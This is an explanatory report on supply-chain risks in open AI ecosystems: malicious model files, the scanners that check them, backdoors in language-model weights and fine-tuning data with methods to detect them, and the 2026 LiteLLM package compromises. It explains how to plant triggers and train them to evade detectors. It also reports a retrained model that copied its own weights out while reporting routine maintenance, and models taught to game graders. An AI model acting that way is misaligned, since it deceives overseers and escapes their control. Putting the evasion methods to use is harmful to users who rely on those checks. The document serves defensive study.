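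The researchers found that 67,009 of 128,487 Python files could run during loading, and checked these with three tools that look for programming mistakes. On Hugging Face, the tools reported problems in 4.6% to 7.7% of the repositories with custom code. On OpenCSG, the range was 0.5% to 31.9%, so the result depends heavily on the tool. Many warnings were minor. In one tool's results for Hugging Face, 78% concerned `assert`, a routine Python statement for checking assumptions. Another tool's warnings were mostly about code that loads pickle files, which is a more serious problem.

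Siddiq and colleagues also searched for known malware. About 7% of the Hugging Face repositories with custom code matched at least one malware signature, but 83% of the matches were for a 3D-graphics file format. Four other scanners found nothing in the code that runs during loading. The study found many weaknesses but no clear case of malware.

Checks like these also cover only the current version of the code. The repository's owner, or someone who has taken over the owner's account, can later replace harmless code with malicious code. Users can protect themselves against this by specifying the exact version to load. But in the more than 600 developer discussions that Siddiq and colleagues read, some people confused specifying a version with trusting the code, and others thought that trust_remote_code only allowed the library to read a model's description.

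### Scanners and their lists

Many scanners read a file's instructions without running them and check the functions it names against a list of forbidden ones. *The Art of Hide and Seek* (Liu, Meng and colleagues, 2025) explains why such lists stay incomplete. Python has few functions that directly run commands, but many functions in ordinary libraries call them internally, and no list covers all of those library functions.

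A scanner that relies instead on a list of allowed functions raises false alarms about harmless models, because every machine learning library needs its own functions and keeps adding new ones. Hugging Face's pickle scanner uses both kinds of list and leaves users to judge functions that are on neither, although most users lack the expertise.

Liu and colleagues searched common libraries for functions that an attacker could misuse and found 133. Nearly all got past the scanners, and even the best of the four scanners missed 89%. The researchers also found 22 ways that five popular libraries load pickle data, 19 of which no scanner covered. These results show that a determined attacker would have many ways to evade scanners, but because the researchers were looking for gaps, the results do not mean that scanners miss 89% of the malicious files on the hub.

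Hugging Face runs several scanners on each upload and displays the most severe result. With the company's permission, the Digregorio team uploaded demonstrations of its Keras and Skops attacks several weeks after the flaws became public. Hugging Face labeled two malicious Skops files "Safe" because none of the scanners supported the format. It also labeled harmless Keras models that contained a small custom function "Unsafe".

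Such labels affect how careful people are. The same team surveyed 53 people who had loaded or shared models. When the researchers showed them Keras code with safe mode on instead of off, their average comfort rose from 4.5 to 7.8 out of 10, and the number worried about malicious code fell from 44 to 8. Thirty-nine said they would feel more comfortable loading a model from a hub with scanners. The sample was small, and the researchers recruited it through social media and personal contacts.

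### Restricting what a file can do

Software can limit what a model file may do while it loads, instead of scanning the file beforehand. PyTorch's weights-only mode allows a short list of functions and stops loading if the file names any other. PyTorch introduced the mode in 2022 and made it the default in version 2.6. The mode also blocks some legitimate models. Kellas and colleagues checked 1,426 popular repositories that offered only pickle files and found that 15.4% had at least one model that the mode would block. These repositories had 79.6 million downloads in a month. Some libraries therefore turn the mode off, including the text-analysis library flair, and people who load its models may not know that the protection is missing.

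Kellas and colleagues' tool, PickleBall, makes a separate list for each library. It reads the library's source code, starting with the type of model the user expects, and works out which objects and functions the loader needs to rebuild it. During loading, it replaces anything outside the list with an empty placeholder, which raises an error only if the model uses it. A harmless model can therefore still work even if the list omits something unimportant.

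In tests, PickleBall blocked all 84 malicious models and loaded 79.8% of 252 harmless models from 16 libraries, compared with 62.3% for the weights-only mode. For 11 libraries, both methods loaded every model. The weights-only mode loaded none of the models from flair, the audio library PyAnnote and two versions of the image-recognition library YOLO. PickleBall loaded 17 of 18 flair models and 10 of 14 PyAnnote models, but only about 30% of the YOLO models. In some of the failures, the library and the model file used different names for the same component.

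PickleBall added less than 3% to loading times on average, and building a list of permitted functions took under 30 seconds. But Kellas and colleagues had to edit the source code of five libraries by hand before the tool could analyse them. An attacker might also combine permitted functions in a harmful way. The researchers knew of no such attack on PickleBall, but they had not ruled one out.

In *ShadowPickle*, Pradhan, Nambiar and Soremekun (2026) tested five open-source tools, including the weights-only mode, against three new attacks. They used 1,000 malicious models for each attack and 3,000 harmless models. The table compares their results with those of Kellas and colleagues. "Rejected" means the tool flagged or blocked a harmless model.

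| Tool | Method | Missed, 2025 | Rejected, 2025 | Missed, 2026 | Rejected, 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PickleScan | Forbidden list | Not tested | Not tested | 100% | 0% |
| ModelScan | Forbidden list | 10.7% | 6.3% | 100% | 0% |
| Fickling | Allowed list and code analysis | Not tested | Not tested | 0% | 94.5% |
| ModelTracer | Loads the model and looks for suspicious actions | 47.6% | 0% | 10.6% | 0% |
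| Weights-only mode | Allowed list during loading | 0% | 37.7% | 32.0% | 1.8% |
| PickleBall | Separate allowed list for each library | 0% | 20.2% | Not tested | Not tested |

ModelScan detected most of the 2025 malware but none of the new attacks. Much of the 2025 malware came from real uploads that other researchers had already identified. Fickling detected all the new attacks but also flagged nearly every harmless model, so its warnings were almost useless for telling malicious models from harmless ones.

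The weights-only mode rejected far fewer harmless models in 2026, probably because the samples differed. Kellas and colleagues chose libraries that add their own object types, while Pradhan and colleagues used popular text-generation models that Hugging Face's scanners had already cleared. The 15.4% from the larger survey better indicates how often the mode causes problems for people who use pickle models.

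All three new attacks depend on an action by the victim. In the strongest, the victim must first install a package that the attacker has prepared. The weights-only mode caught only 39 out of 1,000 cases of this attack, but the failure is partly one of package security, because installing the package already lets untrusted code onto the computer. The other two attacks work only if the victim turns the weights-only mode off, as some legitimate models require.

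Dynamic analysis examines what a model does to the computer when it is loaded. The tool in the 2026 Digregorio study loads a model in an isolated environment, records its requests to the operating system and compares them with the few kinds of action that loading normally requires. It detected all 31 demonstration attacks in the study's tests, including four that used a flaw not yet public. Because detection doesn't depend on how an attack works, the tool should handle new attacks better than a scanner that looks for known functions.

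The tool made no errors on a slightly corrected version of the PickleBall study's set of models, using the team's own definition of malicious. Under the original definition, it missed 21 of 80 malicious models. Most of the 21 only printed a message, and the team did not consider them a threat. The tool could not analyse 12% of the files from Hugging Face because they needed additional software. It also has no defence against malware that behaves harmlessly when it detects that it is being watched.

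Switching to safetensors avoids the problem for weights, but in March 2025, 44.9% of repositories with at least 1,000 monthly downloads still contained pickle files, according to Kellas and colleagues. Repositories that offered both formats had 1.7 billion downloads a month, though many users may have loaded only the safetensors version. Repositories with pickle files but no safetensors version had more than 400 million. The developers of large language models such as Llama 4 and Qwen3 had mostly switched, but people who fine-tuned these models sometimes added a pickle file containing their training settings.

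### What open publishing adds

Pickle is just as dangerous on a private server as on a public hub. A company that keeps its models private but saves them in the usual PyTorch way produces the same kind of file, and the documentation of XGBoost, another popular library, recommends pickle to teams that want to share a model and continue training it. By March 2025, Meta, Google, Microsoft, NVIDIA and Intel had together published more than 500 models only as pickle files. These companies may well use the format internally too, but these studies examined public repositories, so none of them measured how often private teams use it.

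Open hubs differ from internal company storage mainly in how an attacker gets a malicious file to a victim. Anyone with an account on an open hub can upload a malicious model that imitates a popular one and wait for downloads, while an attacker targeting a company's internal models would usually need access to its storage or an employee's help. This supports the claim that decentralised contribution and weak access control increase the risk.

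OpenMMLab publishes openly, but its maintainers review each contribution before accepting it. It had 16 repositories in the study by Siddiq and colleagues, while Hugging Face had more than two million, too many to review by hand. Hugging Face was the only one of the five platforms with documented automatic scanning as of October 2025, and none of them isolated custom code while it ran.

Developers of closed models take on the same risk when they download public models. Ant Group needed a malware detector for its internal copy of Hugging Face because its staff had access to the same files as everyone else. Customers of a closed model, however, are protected from this kind of attack because they send text to a server and receive an answer, without ever loading a model file. This protection comes from hosting, so a company that hosts an open-weight model gives its customers the same protection.

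Much of the remaining risk depends on choices that projects can change while staying open. If a project publishes its weights only in safetensors and uses an architecture that a public library already supports, loading the model runs no code from the repository.

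## Hidden behaviour in shared weights and fine-tuning data

Loading a safetensors file runs no code, but its weights can still contain a backdoor. Anyone who can fine-tune a model can add one and publish the result. The danger depends on whether the backdoor survives what users do to the model next, and whether anyone can find it.

### How an attacker trains a backdoor

Much of the later research builds on *BadNets* (2017), by Gu, Dolan-Gavitt and Garg, although *You Are the Trigger* (2026) traces the idea back to a trojan that Geigel hid in a neural network in 2013. Gu and colleagues considered a user who pays someone else to train a model or downloads a trained one. The user tests the model on held-out examples and rejects it if its accuracy falls below a threshold. The attacker must therefore keep accuracy high on ordinary inputs while making the model respond to the trigger.

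Training adjusts the weights θ to reduce a loss ℓ, which measures how far each output is from the desired one. When the attacker mixes triggered examples with clean ones, the total loss has two parts:

L(θ) = Σ ℓ(f(x, θ), y) + λ Σ ℓ(f(x ⊕ τ, θ), y*)

The first sum runs over the clean examples, with their correct answers y. The second runs over the poisoned examples, where x ⊕ τ is an input with the trigger τ added and y* is the answer the attacker wants. λ sets how much the second sum counts. An attacker who controls only the data can get the same effect as a larger λ by adding more poisoned examples. Both sums can be small at once because the model can use the trigger to distinguish poisoned inputs from clean ones.

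Ordinary tests can miss a backdoor because their examples do not contain the trigger that activates it. Gu and colleagues trained a network to misread American traffic signs with a mark on them, such as a yellow Post-it note, and its accuracy on unmarked signs fell by less than one percentage point.

The same method works for language models. *A Backdoor Trigger Is Legible in Fine-Tune Weights* (Khilar, 2026) describes small models trained to name capital cities correctly even when the user suggested a wrong answer. But if the question began with "Quartz ledger:", the models agreed with the user. The phrase is four tokens long and the models' vocabulary has 49,152 tokens, so there are about six quintillion possible four-token phrases. A tester who tried phrases at random would have almost no chance of finding the trigger.

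### What survives after download

People usually adapt a downloaded model before using it. Gu and colleagues retrained their backdoored network to recognise Swedish signs, as a developer might do with a model from a public repository. The new network still did 25% worse on average when the trigger was present. Such retraining often replaces only the last few layers, so the earlier ones can still recognise the trigger. The new data also contains no triggered examples, so retraining doesn't directly correct the model's response to them.

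Language models can inherit backdoors in the same way. Souly and colleagues found that training on clean text weakened a backdoor only slowly, and in Hu and colleagues' experiments a backdoor survived all the later training stages. Safety training does not reliably remove backdoors either. Microsoft's *Detecting backdoored language models at scale* (2026) cites earlier work by Anthropic in which several kinds of safety training failed to do so.

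Khilar's experiments give more recent figures, although they were designed to hide backdoors from a detector. In one, Khilar planted a backdoor in the later layers of GPT-2-medium, an older open model, then retrained the early layers on clean data for up to eight passes. None of the 20 resulting models lost the backdoor, and average attack success stayed at 98% or higher. Retraining every layer would have been a harder test. One small Qwen model lost its backdoor completely.

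Another of these experiments resembles model merging, in which people combine the weights of several fine-tuned models. Khilar took eight models with a backdoor in their later layers and added the weight changes from a clean fine-tuned model to thirteen early layers. This removed the backdoor from four of them. Adding the changes to only six layers removed none of the four backdoors tested. So merging with a clean model may remove a backdoor by chance, but the person doing it would not know whether it had.

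Adding random noise of the same size to those thirteen layers had no effect on attack success. But the noise was only about 0.1% of the size of the original weights. Strong compression, which rounds the weights, usually changes them much more, so this result doesn't show that backdoors would survive it.

An attacker can even design a backdoor that fine-tuning itself activates, as in work by Gloaguen and colleagues cited in *You Are the Trigger*. Such a model could pass every behavioural test at download and start misbehaving after the user fine-tunes it on harmless data.

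### When clean data strengthens the poison

A backdoor can also enter through the fine-tuning data, which developers often assemble from several public datasets. *Homeopathic Learning* (Clarke, Dubiński et al., 2026) reports cases in which the attack worked because clean examples were added to the poisoned ones, so developers cannot assume that adding clean data is harmless.

Researchers told Qwen3-8B, an open-weight model, to answer only in German, and then had it continue lists of numbers for a user called Michael. The lists contained no German words. A second copy of the model, fine-tuned on 5,000 of these lists, never answered in German. The researchers then added 100,000 lists that the ordinary model had written for other users. After training on the mixture, the model responded in German to 72% of prompts that mentioned Michael and to none of the others.

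The extra training time did not explain the result. Training for just as many steps on the poisoned lists alone produced no German, and 20 times as many poisoned lists produced at most 4% German. The effect vanished in all nine settings where the team removed the name from the data. The clean data had to resemble the poisoned data. When the team replaced all the clean lists with general instructions, the German answers disappeared.

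Clarke and colleagues suggest that the number task and the name Michael always appear together in the poisoned lists, so either could explain the German influence. Training tends to link the influence to the task, which is the stronger signal, so it doesn't show in normal conversation, where nobody asks for numbers. The clean lists contain the same task without the German influence, which makes the name the better explanation.

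They express this in a simple formula for the share L of the behaviour that the trigger brings out:

L = 1 / (1 + c/n_p + c/(a + q·n_c))

Here n_p and n_c are the numbers of poisoned and clean examples, and q runs from 0 for unrelated clean data to 1 for a perfect match. The constants a and c represent how hard it is to train the model to link the behaviour to the task and to the trigger, respectively. With the team's illustrative values of 50 and 1,500, 5,000 poisoned examples alone give L = 0.03, and adding 100,000 matching clean examples raises L to 0.76. The formula does not explain why a smaller model, Gemma-3-4B, learned the German behaviour from 50,000 or more poisoned lists with no clean data.

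A trait normally passes between models through unrelated numbers only if both models start from the same weights. But correctly labelled data strengthened a hidden behaviour even without that condition. Training an image classifier on 500 mislabelled digits with a white patch caused it to read 9.8% of other patched digits as a 7. Adding 9,000 correctly labelled digits without the patch raised this to 60.5%.

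The team also tested a more worrying behaviour, using examples in which an assistant is told to game the test that grades its work and does so. After training on these examples alone, Qwen3-8B gave misaligned answers to 6.7% of unrelated questions under the same instructions, compared with 4.3% before training. When four fifths of the training examples were clean, the figure rose to 15.7% with those instructions but was only 4.5% with a normal prompt.

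A developer who tests each dataset separately could therefore approve two that produce a backdoor when combined. The evidence comes mostly from two small language models and from data the researchers made themselves. They did not test the effect in pretraining, where Souly and colleagues found that a near-constant number of poisoned documents was enough to create a backdoor, regardless of the amount of clean text.

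In other fine-tuning experiments, the share of poisoned examples mattered more than their number. *Phantom Transfer and the Basic Science of Data Poisoning* reports that 2,000 poisoned examples mixed with 3,000 clean ones worked as well as 4,000 mixed with 6,000. Strong defences that filtered or altered the data had little effect. No single threshold for a safe amount of poison fits all these results.

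### Training data that passes a safety screen

Developers also use language models to flag fine-tuning examples that look harmful. Balcells Obeso, Qi and colleagues (2026) tested this screening at Anthropic in *Automated Subtle Emergent Misalignment Research*. They asked Claude for fine-tuning examples that would teach a small research model to misbehave without alerting a monitor much like the ones the company uses. Claude could practise against the monitor without limit.

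According to Infobae's *Anthropic logró que Claude escribiera textos "inocentes" sobre apicultura y lucha libre* (2026), each dataset could contain up to 5,000 examples, and it failed if the monitor flagged more than 10% of them or more than 100 in total. The researchers then trained the small model on the data and tested whether it would sabotage a monitoring system, blame a colleague, try to preserve itself or plant faults in a program. Several Claude agents worked in parallel and shared a record of earlier attempts.

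With enough attempts, Claude succeeded in creating datasets that made models misaligned, mostly by using fiction and role-play. Its best datasets caused broader misalignment than known datasets from earlier research, and had very few flagged examples. In one test, a retrained model copied its own weights to an outside server and reported only routine maintenance. A monitor that judges examples one at a time is poorly suited to catching such data, because the individual examples looked acceptable and the harmful pattern appeared only across thousands of them.

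The setup favoured the attacker, because Claude had full access to the monitor and did not have to imitate real training data. Anthropic also uses other defences. Because the misbehaviour needed no secret trigger, behavioural tests of the finished model revealed what the data screen had missed. Those tests would be much less useful against the kind of data Clarke and colleagues studied, where the model behaves normally until the trigger appears.

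*Scaling Trends for Data Poisoning in LLMs* tested 24 models with 1.5 to 72 billion parameters and found that the larger ones learned harmful behaviour more readily from small amounts of poisoned data. It also showed that OpenAI's closed GPT models remained vulnerable to fine-tuning on poisoned data despite the company's moderation systems.

### Finding a backdoor in open weights

Microsoft's scanner, announced in February 2026, relies on the tendency of backdoored models to memorise the examples used to implant the backdoor. It first prompts the model with the formatting markers of its chat template, which can make the model repeat fragments of that training data. *Extracting and Reconstructing LLM Backdoor Triggers* (2026), the research behind the scanner, found that the leaked text often contains a full poisoned example, including the trigger. The scanner then picks out suspicious strings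 and tests how each affects the model's behaviour. A trigger tends to draw the model's attention away from the rest of the prompt and make its output unusually predictable.

The search does not have to find the exact phrase. Microsoft found that part of a trigger, sometimes even a single token, is often enough to activate a backdoor. *Defense Against LLM Backdoors using Critical Neuron Isolation Pruning* (2026) reports that entirely different words can also activate one.

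Khilar's method checks a suspect model without running it. It subtracts a trusted reference model's weights from the suspect's and calculates how strongly the difference acts on each token in the vocabulary. The raw scores are almost useless, because two unrelated clean fine-tunes of the same base model rank the tokens in much the same way, with a correlation of 0.78. So the method compares each token's score with its average across a few clean models and looks for the token that stands out most. For the "Quartz ledger:" model, that token was "ledger".

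A third approach needs only the model's outputs. *An Empirical Study of Output-to-Input Loops for Black-Box Backdoor Detection* (2026) tests feeding each output back to the model as the next prompt to see whether the trigger eventually appears.

| Method | What it needs | Backdoors found | False alarms |
|---|---|---|---|
| Microsoft's scanner | The weights | 36 of 41 models | 0 of 13 clean models |
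| Khilar's method | The weights, the base model and several clean fine-tunes | 14 of 14 models | 0 of 6 clean models |
| Output-to-input loops | Only the model's answers | In 2.16% of iterations | In 0.17% of iterations on clean models |

The scanner's figures are those reported in *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026). Khilar's method at first flagged two of the six clean models, but these false alarms disappeared after a correction for differences in training settings.

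These false-alarm rates were measured on very few models. Zero errors in 13 models is compatible with a true rate of about 20%, and zero in six with almost 40%. On a hub with nearly two million models, even a 1% rate would produce about 20,000 false alarms. Each iteration of the loops finds very little, so if one model in a hundred had a backdoor, only about one alarm in nine would be genuine.

The scanner works best when the trigger always produces the same response, and less well when the output varies, as when a backdoor makes a model write insecure code. Triggers that depend on meaning are also difficult. *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning* (2026) examined a backdoor that responded to an obsession with a fictional franchise. Only one of 512 texts the model produced without a prompt was related to the franchise, and that one would not have activated the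 backdoor. Qin, Hua and colleagues tried to work backwards from a known harmful action to the situation that triggers it. They succeeded with toy backdoors but failed in more realistic settings.

Agents give attackers more places to hide a trigger. *Backdoor Decontamination Dynamics in LLM Agents* (2026) used backdoors that respond to a user's location or to a range of internet addresses, both of which appear in the agent's standing instructions. A search for strange phrases could easily miss a trigger such as a city name, because it looks ordinary.

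An attacker who knows the detector can also train against it. Khilar added the detector's score for the trigger to the training loss as a penalty, so that training both taught the model the trigger and hid it from the detector. The detector then failed on both backdoors tested, while the backdoors worked every time and ordinary accuracy did not change. Some traces remained in individual layers, which a better detector might be able to use. Khilar also cites proofs by Goldwasser and colleagues that, for certain simple networks and under standard cryptographic assumptions, an attacker who sets the weights directly can plant a backdoor that no efficient inspection will reveal. The proofs do not cover attackers who can only add poisoned training data.

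Model size is another obstacle. Khilar's main results come from models with fewer than half a billion parameters. In earlier work that Khilar reviews, a method that classified small add-on weight files as clean or poisoned separated them perfectly for a model with 1.5 billion parameters. For a model with 7 billion, its score fell to 0.65, where 0.5 is chance.

Detecting that a model has a backdoor is easier than finding out what the backdoor does. *Detecting Whether an LLM has been Backdoored*, a benchmark study that included a backdoor designed to evade detection, found that some techniques could flag poisoned models but none reliably revealed the hidden behaviour. Even a recovered trigger may not show how to repair the model. When Khilar restored the original values of all the weights that the method reads, the backdoor still worked 97% of the time.

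Watching for the trigger while the model is in use may be more practical. On Llama 3.1 8B, the method in *Mechanistic Anomaly Detection via Functional Attribution* (2026) distinguished inputs with a simple trigger from normal ones almost perfectly, scoring about 0.99 on the same scale. Complex triggers that depended on context were harder to detect with methods that examine a model's internal activity.

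### Who can republish and who can inspect

Researchers planted all the language-model backdoors in these experiments. None of the studies reports an attacker hiding a backdoor in the weights of a public language model that other people then used. The malicious uploads that earlier scans found on Hugging Face contained harmful code, which is a different attack. The studies also don't include a scan of a whole hub for poisoned weights, so the number of such models is unknown. Because current detectors can miss so much, the lack of documented cases is weak evidence that there are none.

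Exposure is easier to judge. Anyone can download an open-weight model, add a backdoor and publish the altered version, and people who build on it may pass the backdoor on. This supports the claim about decentralised contribution, though mainly for derivatives, since users who get the official weights directly from the original developer avoid this route. A digital signature can help confirm a file's origin, but it cannot show that the signer's weights are free of backdoors.

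Open weights also let outsiders look for hidden behaviour. Microsoft's scanner does not work on models available only through an API, and Khilar's method needs the weights of both the suspect model and its base model. Customers of a closed model can at most run tests such as the output-to-input loops, which rarely find anything. They cannot publish an altered copy of the model, but they have to trust its developer because they cannot inspect the weights themselves. The developer can inspect the weights and the training data, and may do so more thoroughly than any outsider, but customers usually cannot confirm this.

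Inspection protects users of open models only if someone with the right skills inspects the version they download. Most derivatives probably get no such inspection. Attackers can also practise against public detectors, as Khilar's penalty experiment shows. Closed developers can keep their detectors secret, but those that sell fine-tuning still accept training data from strangers, and their screening can miss harmful examples too.

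## Who can publish and release: compromised accounts, packages and hubs

Few users can inspect the weights or code they download, so most rely on the name attached to them. That works only if the registry stops strangers from publishing under a trusted name. The claim about weak access control is that open registries require too little proof of identity or permission to stop them.

Access control covers permission to publish something new, to change a component that people already trust, and to run code on a platform's own machines. Open projects let almost anyone publish something new. People create 700 to 800 projects a day on PyPI, the public registry from which most Python programs install packages, according to PyPI's *Incident Report* (2026). Only a project's maintainers may release a new version of an existing package, and since the start of 2024 PyPI has required two-factor authentication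 from everyone who publishes. Platforms try to keep outsiders from running any code on internal machines, but they also process the files that outsiders upload.

Most malware on PyPI comes in new packages, which the attacker has to get someone to install. Malware in a new version of a popular package spreads without this step, because many computers install the latest version automatically. Attackers put malware in new versions of the same popular AI package twice in 2026.

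### LiteLLM in March 2026

LiteLLM is an open-source Python library and gateway that lets an application use models from many companies through one interface. TecnoAndroid's *LiteLLM compromesso* (2026) reported 92 million downloads a month and listed NVIDIA, Netflix, AT&T and Okta among its users. A computer that runs LiteLLM often holds keys for several AI providers and for cloud accounts, so it is a valuable target.

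The March attack began in a different project, Trivy, an open-source security scanner that many teams run automatically before each release. On March 19, attackers changed the version tags in the repository of Trivy's GitHub add-on to point to a malicious release, according to Snyk's *How a Poisoned Security Scanner Became the Key to Backdooring LiteLLM*. A tag is a label that anyone with write access can move to different code, so projects that requested a familiar version could receive the attackers' code.

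LiteLLM's build system ran the malicious scanner. *Security Townhall Updates* (Dholakia and Jaff, 2026), by LiteLLM's chief executive and chief technology officer, describes three mistakes that made this so damaging. The team had not locked the scanner to a known version, all build steps shared one environment, and that environment contained the permanent credentials for publishing to PyPI and to the registries for Docker images, which are ready-to-run copies of the software. The scanner could therefore read the credentials for releasing the product, although it only had to look for security flaws.

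The attackers used these credentials to upload two malicious versions directly to PyPI on March 24. They did not change the public source code, so reading it would not have revealed the malware. LiteLLM's *Security Update* (2026) reports that version 1.82.7 hid the malware in the gateway's server code. Version 1.82.8 also added a file that Python runs whenever it starts, even to run a program that doesn't use LiteLLM. The malware collected cloud credentials, database passwords, SSH keys and other secrets, encrypted them and sent them to a web address that imitated the company's.

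A programming error by the attackers exposed the malware, which would probably have stayed up longer otherwise. Their startup file launched another Python process, which ran the startup file again, and so on until the computer ran out of memory. Callum McMahon of FutureSearch traced such a crash to LiteLLM and published the finding, which spread through Reddit and Hacker News within an hour. PyPI received 13 reports from users.

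LiteLLM says the compromised package was available for about 40 minutes, while PyPI says it was up for 2 hours and 32 minutes before being quarantined and was downloaded more than 119,000 times. PyPI's figure is more plausible. PyPI estimates that people normally install LiteLLM about 1,700 times a minute, which would make only 68,000 installations of all versions in 40 minutes.

PyPI estimates that 40% to 50% of LiteLLM installations at the time took the newest version. Projects that had pinned LiteLLM to an exact version did not receive the malware. LiteLLM's official Docker image was safe for the same reason.

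*LiteLLM hit by second supply chain attack this year* (Help Net Security, 2026) reports that in August the security company Hudson Rock linked a 153-gigabyte archive of stolen data to 2,488 corporate domains, including those of AWS, Samsung, Cisco and Salesforce. SOCRadar's *LiteLLM Supply Chain Attack* (2026) found that 95% of the roughly 2,500 affected organisations had been exposed before the malicious LiteLLM versions appeared, during five days in which the attackers were already collecting data. That leaves about 125 organisations for the period that began with the LiteLLM releases, although news reports often attribute all of them to LiteLLM. SOCRadar describes its figures as reconstructed exposure, not a count of confirmed victims.

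### The first repair

LiteLLM paused its releases, replaced its credentials and hired Google's Mandiant security team to investigate. It deleted about 6,000 old code branches and locked its GitHub build tools to specific versions. It also began to separate testing, security scanning and publishing, so that a malicious scanner could no longer read the publishing credentials. It started a programme that pays outsiders who report security flaws and places supply-chain problems in its highest category.

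The most important change was trusted publishing. A PyPI token is normally a long-lived password, which a thief can use months after stealing it. With trusted publishing, maintainers tell PyPI which automated workflow, in which repository, may release the package. When that workflow runs, PyPI verifies its identity and issues a token that soon expires, so there is no permanent publishing password to steal. PyPI can also attach an attestation to the release, so users can notice when a version did not come from the usual workflow.

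This would have blocked the route the attackers took in March, because they uploaded the files with a stolen password and bypassed LiteLLM's workflow. But trusted publishing only identifies the workflow. It does not show whether an attacker started the workflow or whether the code is safe.

IT-Administrator's *LiteLLM* describes further protections that LiteLLM had by October. The company released from a private repository, signed its Docker images and allowed no changes to their version tags. Only an account tied to one specific office laptop could publish.

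### LiteLLM in October 2026

Jensen and Wang (2026), in *The attack chain behind the v1.107.0 LiteLLM release*, traced the second attack to a master key that LiteLLM had mistakenly put in a public repository in May. The key gave access to an internal tool that the company used to run AI coding agents. According to The Hacker News' *Leaked LiteLLM Master Key Let Attackers Steal GitHub Tokens* (2026), the team soon noticed the mistake, removed the file that contained the key and noted that the key needed revoking, but nobody revoked it.

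On October 10, an attacker used the key to enter the tool and found a GitHub token in it. The agents needed the token to propose code changes, which requires few rights, but it belonged to an owner of LiteLLM's GitHub organisation and carried all of the owner's rights. The attacker created temporary branches in two internal repositories, ran workflows in them that sent out two engineers' tokens, and deleted the records of these runs minutes later. The attacker now controlled three accounts and waited eleven days before using them for a release.

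Normally, an engineer at LiteLLM started a release and the account tied to the office laptop approved it. During the week of the attack, the company temporarily let any engineer approve a release that another had started, so that it could deliver bug fixes to customers more often.

On the morning of October 21, the attacker used the owner's rights to override the protection that normally prevents unapproved changes to important branches, then changed the release process to take its code from a repository under "Berri-AI", which differs from the real "BerriAI" by a hyphen. The attacker used one stolen account to start the release, another to approve it, and the third to delete the records afterwards. Version 1.107.0 appeared on PyPI at 11:39 UTC, and the Docker images followed seven minutes later.

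As in March, the malware ran whenever Python started. Besides cloud and developer credentials, it looked for saved browser logins and the login files of AI coding tools such as Codex, Claude, Gemini and Cursor. It also tried to read AI providers' keys from LiteLLM's database, although researchers at the security company Socket cautioned that this showed what the attackers wanted, not what they obtained. A second component checked a file on GitHub for further instructions, but the file was empty when Socket looked.

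Some of the theft succeeded. Researchers at the security company Wiz saw the attacker testing stolen AWS credentials about four and a half hours after the data left the victims' computers. The attacker checked whether the accounts could reach AI models on Amazon Bedrock, apparently to run the models at the victims' expense. In a few cases, the attacker then listed the account's users, roles and access keys.

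Several security companies spotted the malicious version within six minutes, without waiting for a crash. Wiz estimated about 49,000 downloads (Martin, 2026, *Popular AI tool LiteLLM says unrevoked key allowed hackers to target users*).

| | March 2026 | October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Upload to first report | 1 hour 19 minutes | About 26 minutes |
| First report to quarantine on PyPI | 1 hour 12 minutes | 1 hour 17 minutes |
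| Total time on PyPI | 2 hours 32 minutes | About 1 hour 43 minutes |
| Downloads | More than 119,000 | About 49,000 |
| Share of normal installations in that time | 40% to 50% | About 20% |
| Official Docker image | Safe | Malicious for up to two and a half hours |

Lidor Machluf, a researcher at the security company Upwind, made the October report in the table. Outsiders reported the problem much sooner than in March, but the time from the first report to the quarantine was no shorter. The 20% share is a rough estimate based on Socket's figure of 23 million downloads a week. If it is right, fewer users were installing new versions automatically, perhaps because of the March incident. But the two download counts come from different organisations, so different counting methods may explain part of the drop.

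### Why the repair did not hold

LiteLLM had removed the weaknesses that the March attackers used, but the October attacker got in through a tool outside the release process and then used that process as designed. LiteLLM said its pipeline "built, signed and published" the malware.

| Problem in March | Repair | What happened in October |
|---|---|---|
| The build environment contained permanent publishing passwords | Trusted publishing with short-lived tokens | The attacker made the trusted workflow publish the malware |
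| Users had no signature to check on Docker images | Signed images | The workflow signed the malicious images |
| One stolen password was enough to publish | Approval from an account tied to an office laptop | The company had relaxed the rule that week |
| A malicious scanner could read release credentials | Separate environments and fixed tool versions | The attacker did not need a malicious scanner |

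The temporary approval rule still required two engineers, but GitHub can only count accounts, not people, and the attacker had more than one account. Requiring the office laptop would have been a bigger obstacle, because stealing a token does not give an attacker the device. That requirement might not have been enough either, since the attacker also had an owner's rights and could change other protections.

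The signatures may have made matters worse for careful users. People who ran the official Docker image were safe in March, but in October anyone who fetched the image tagged "latest" received malware signed by LiteLLM's own pipeline. The image's build records were more informative than the signature because they named the imitation repository as the source, but a user would have had to notice one hyphen in the repository's name.

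The company's first explanation of the October attack was also wrong. On the day of the attack, it suspected that the attacker had entered an internal LiteLLM server through a recently patched flaw and found the GitHub tokens in its logs. It published the account of the unrevoked key two days later. Articles from the first day still describe the earlier theory.

LiteLLM replaced its image-signing key on October 23, and in November it switched to keyless signing, in which the workflow authenticates for each signature instead of using a stored key that someone could steal. Keyless signing alone would not have stopped the October attack, because the attacker controlled the workflow that did the signing. Either revoking the leaked key in May or limiting the agents' token to the rights they needed would have blocked the attacker's route.

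### Microsoft's agent-framework and the case for waiting

Larger companies lose control of their packages too. On November 17, 2026, two malicious versions of Microsoft's agent-framework, an open-source package for building AI agents, appeared on PyPI. Aikido's *Two malicious agent-framework releases hit PyPI in 33 minutes* reports that both ran every time Python started and stole secrets from Microsoft's cloud and from automated build systems. They were available for about 45 minutes in total.

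The package has about 190,000 downloads a month, or roughly 200 every 45 minutes on average. That is far fewer than LiteLLM has, but an automated build system that installed the package at the wrong moment could have exposed everything it had permission to use.

The later of the two versions, 1.26.2, also targeted the token that a GitHub workflow can request to prove its identity. Trusted publishing relies on these tokens, which expire quickly. A thief who finds one in an old log therefore gains little, but the short lifetime offers much less protection against malware running inside the workflow, which can use a token immediately.

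In May, attackers also published a malicious version of the official Python package of Mistral AI, a French company that sells access to its models. The same campaign hit more than 170 packages on npm, the main registry for JavaScript. According to LiteLLM's *Security Update* (2026), LiteLLM was unaffected because it contacts Mistral's service directly and does not install the package.

A "dependency cooldown" would have protected users from the malicious LiteLLM and agent-framework versions. This setting, which PyPI recommends, makes the installer ignore any version published in, for example, the last three days. PyPI quarantined the LiteLLM versions in less than three hours, and the agent-framework versions were gone in less than one. Lock files also help. They record the exact version and fingerprint of every package, so a new release cannot enter a project until someone updates the file.

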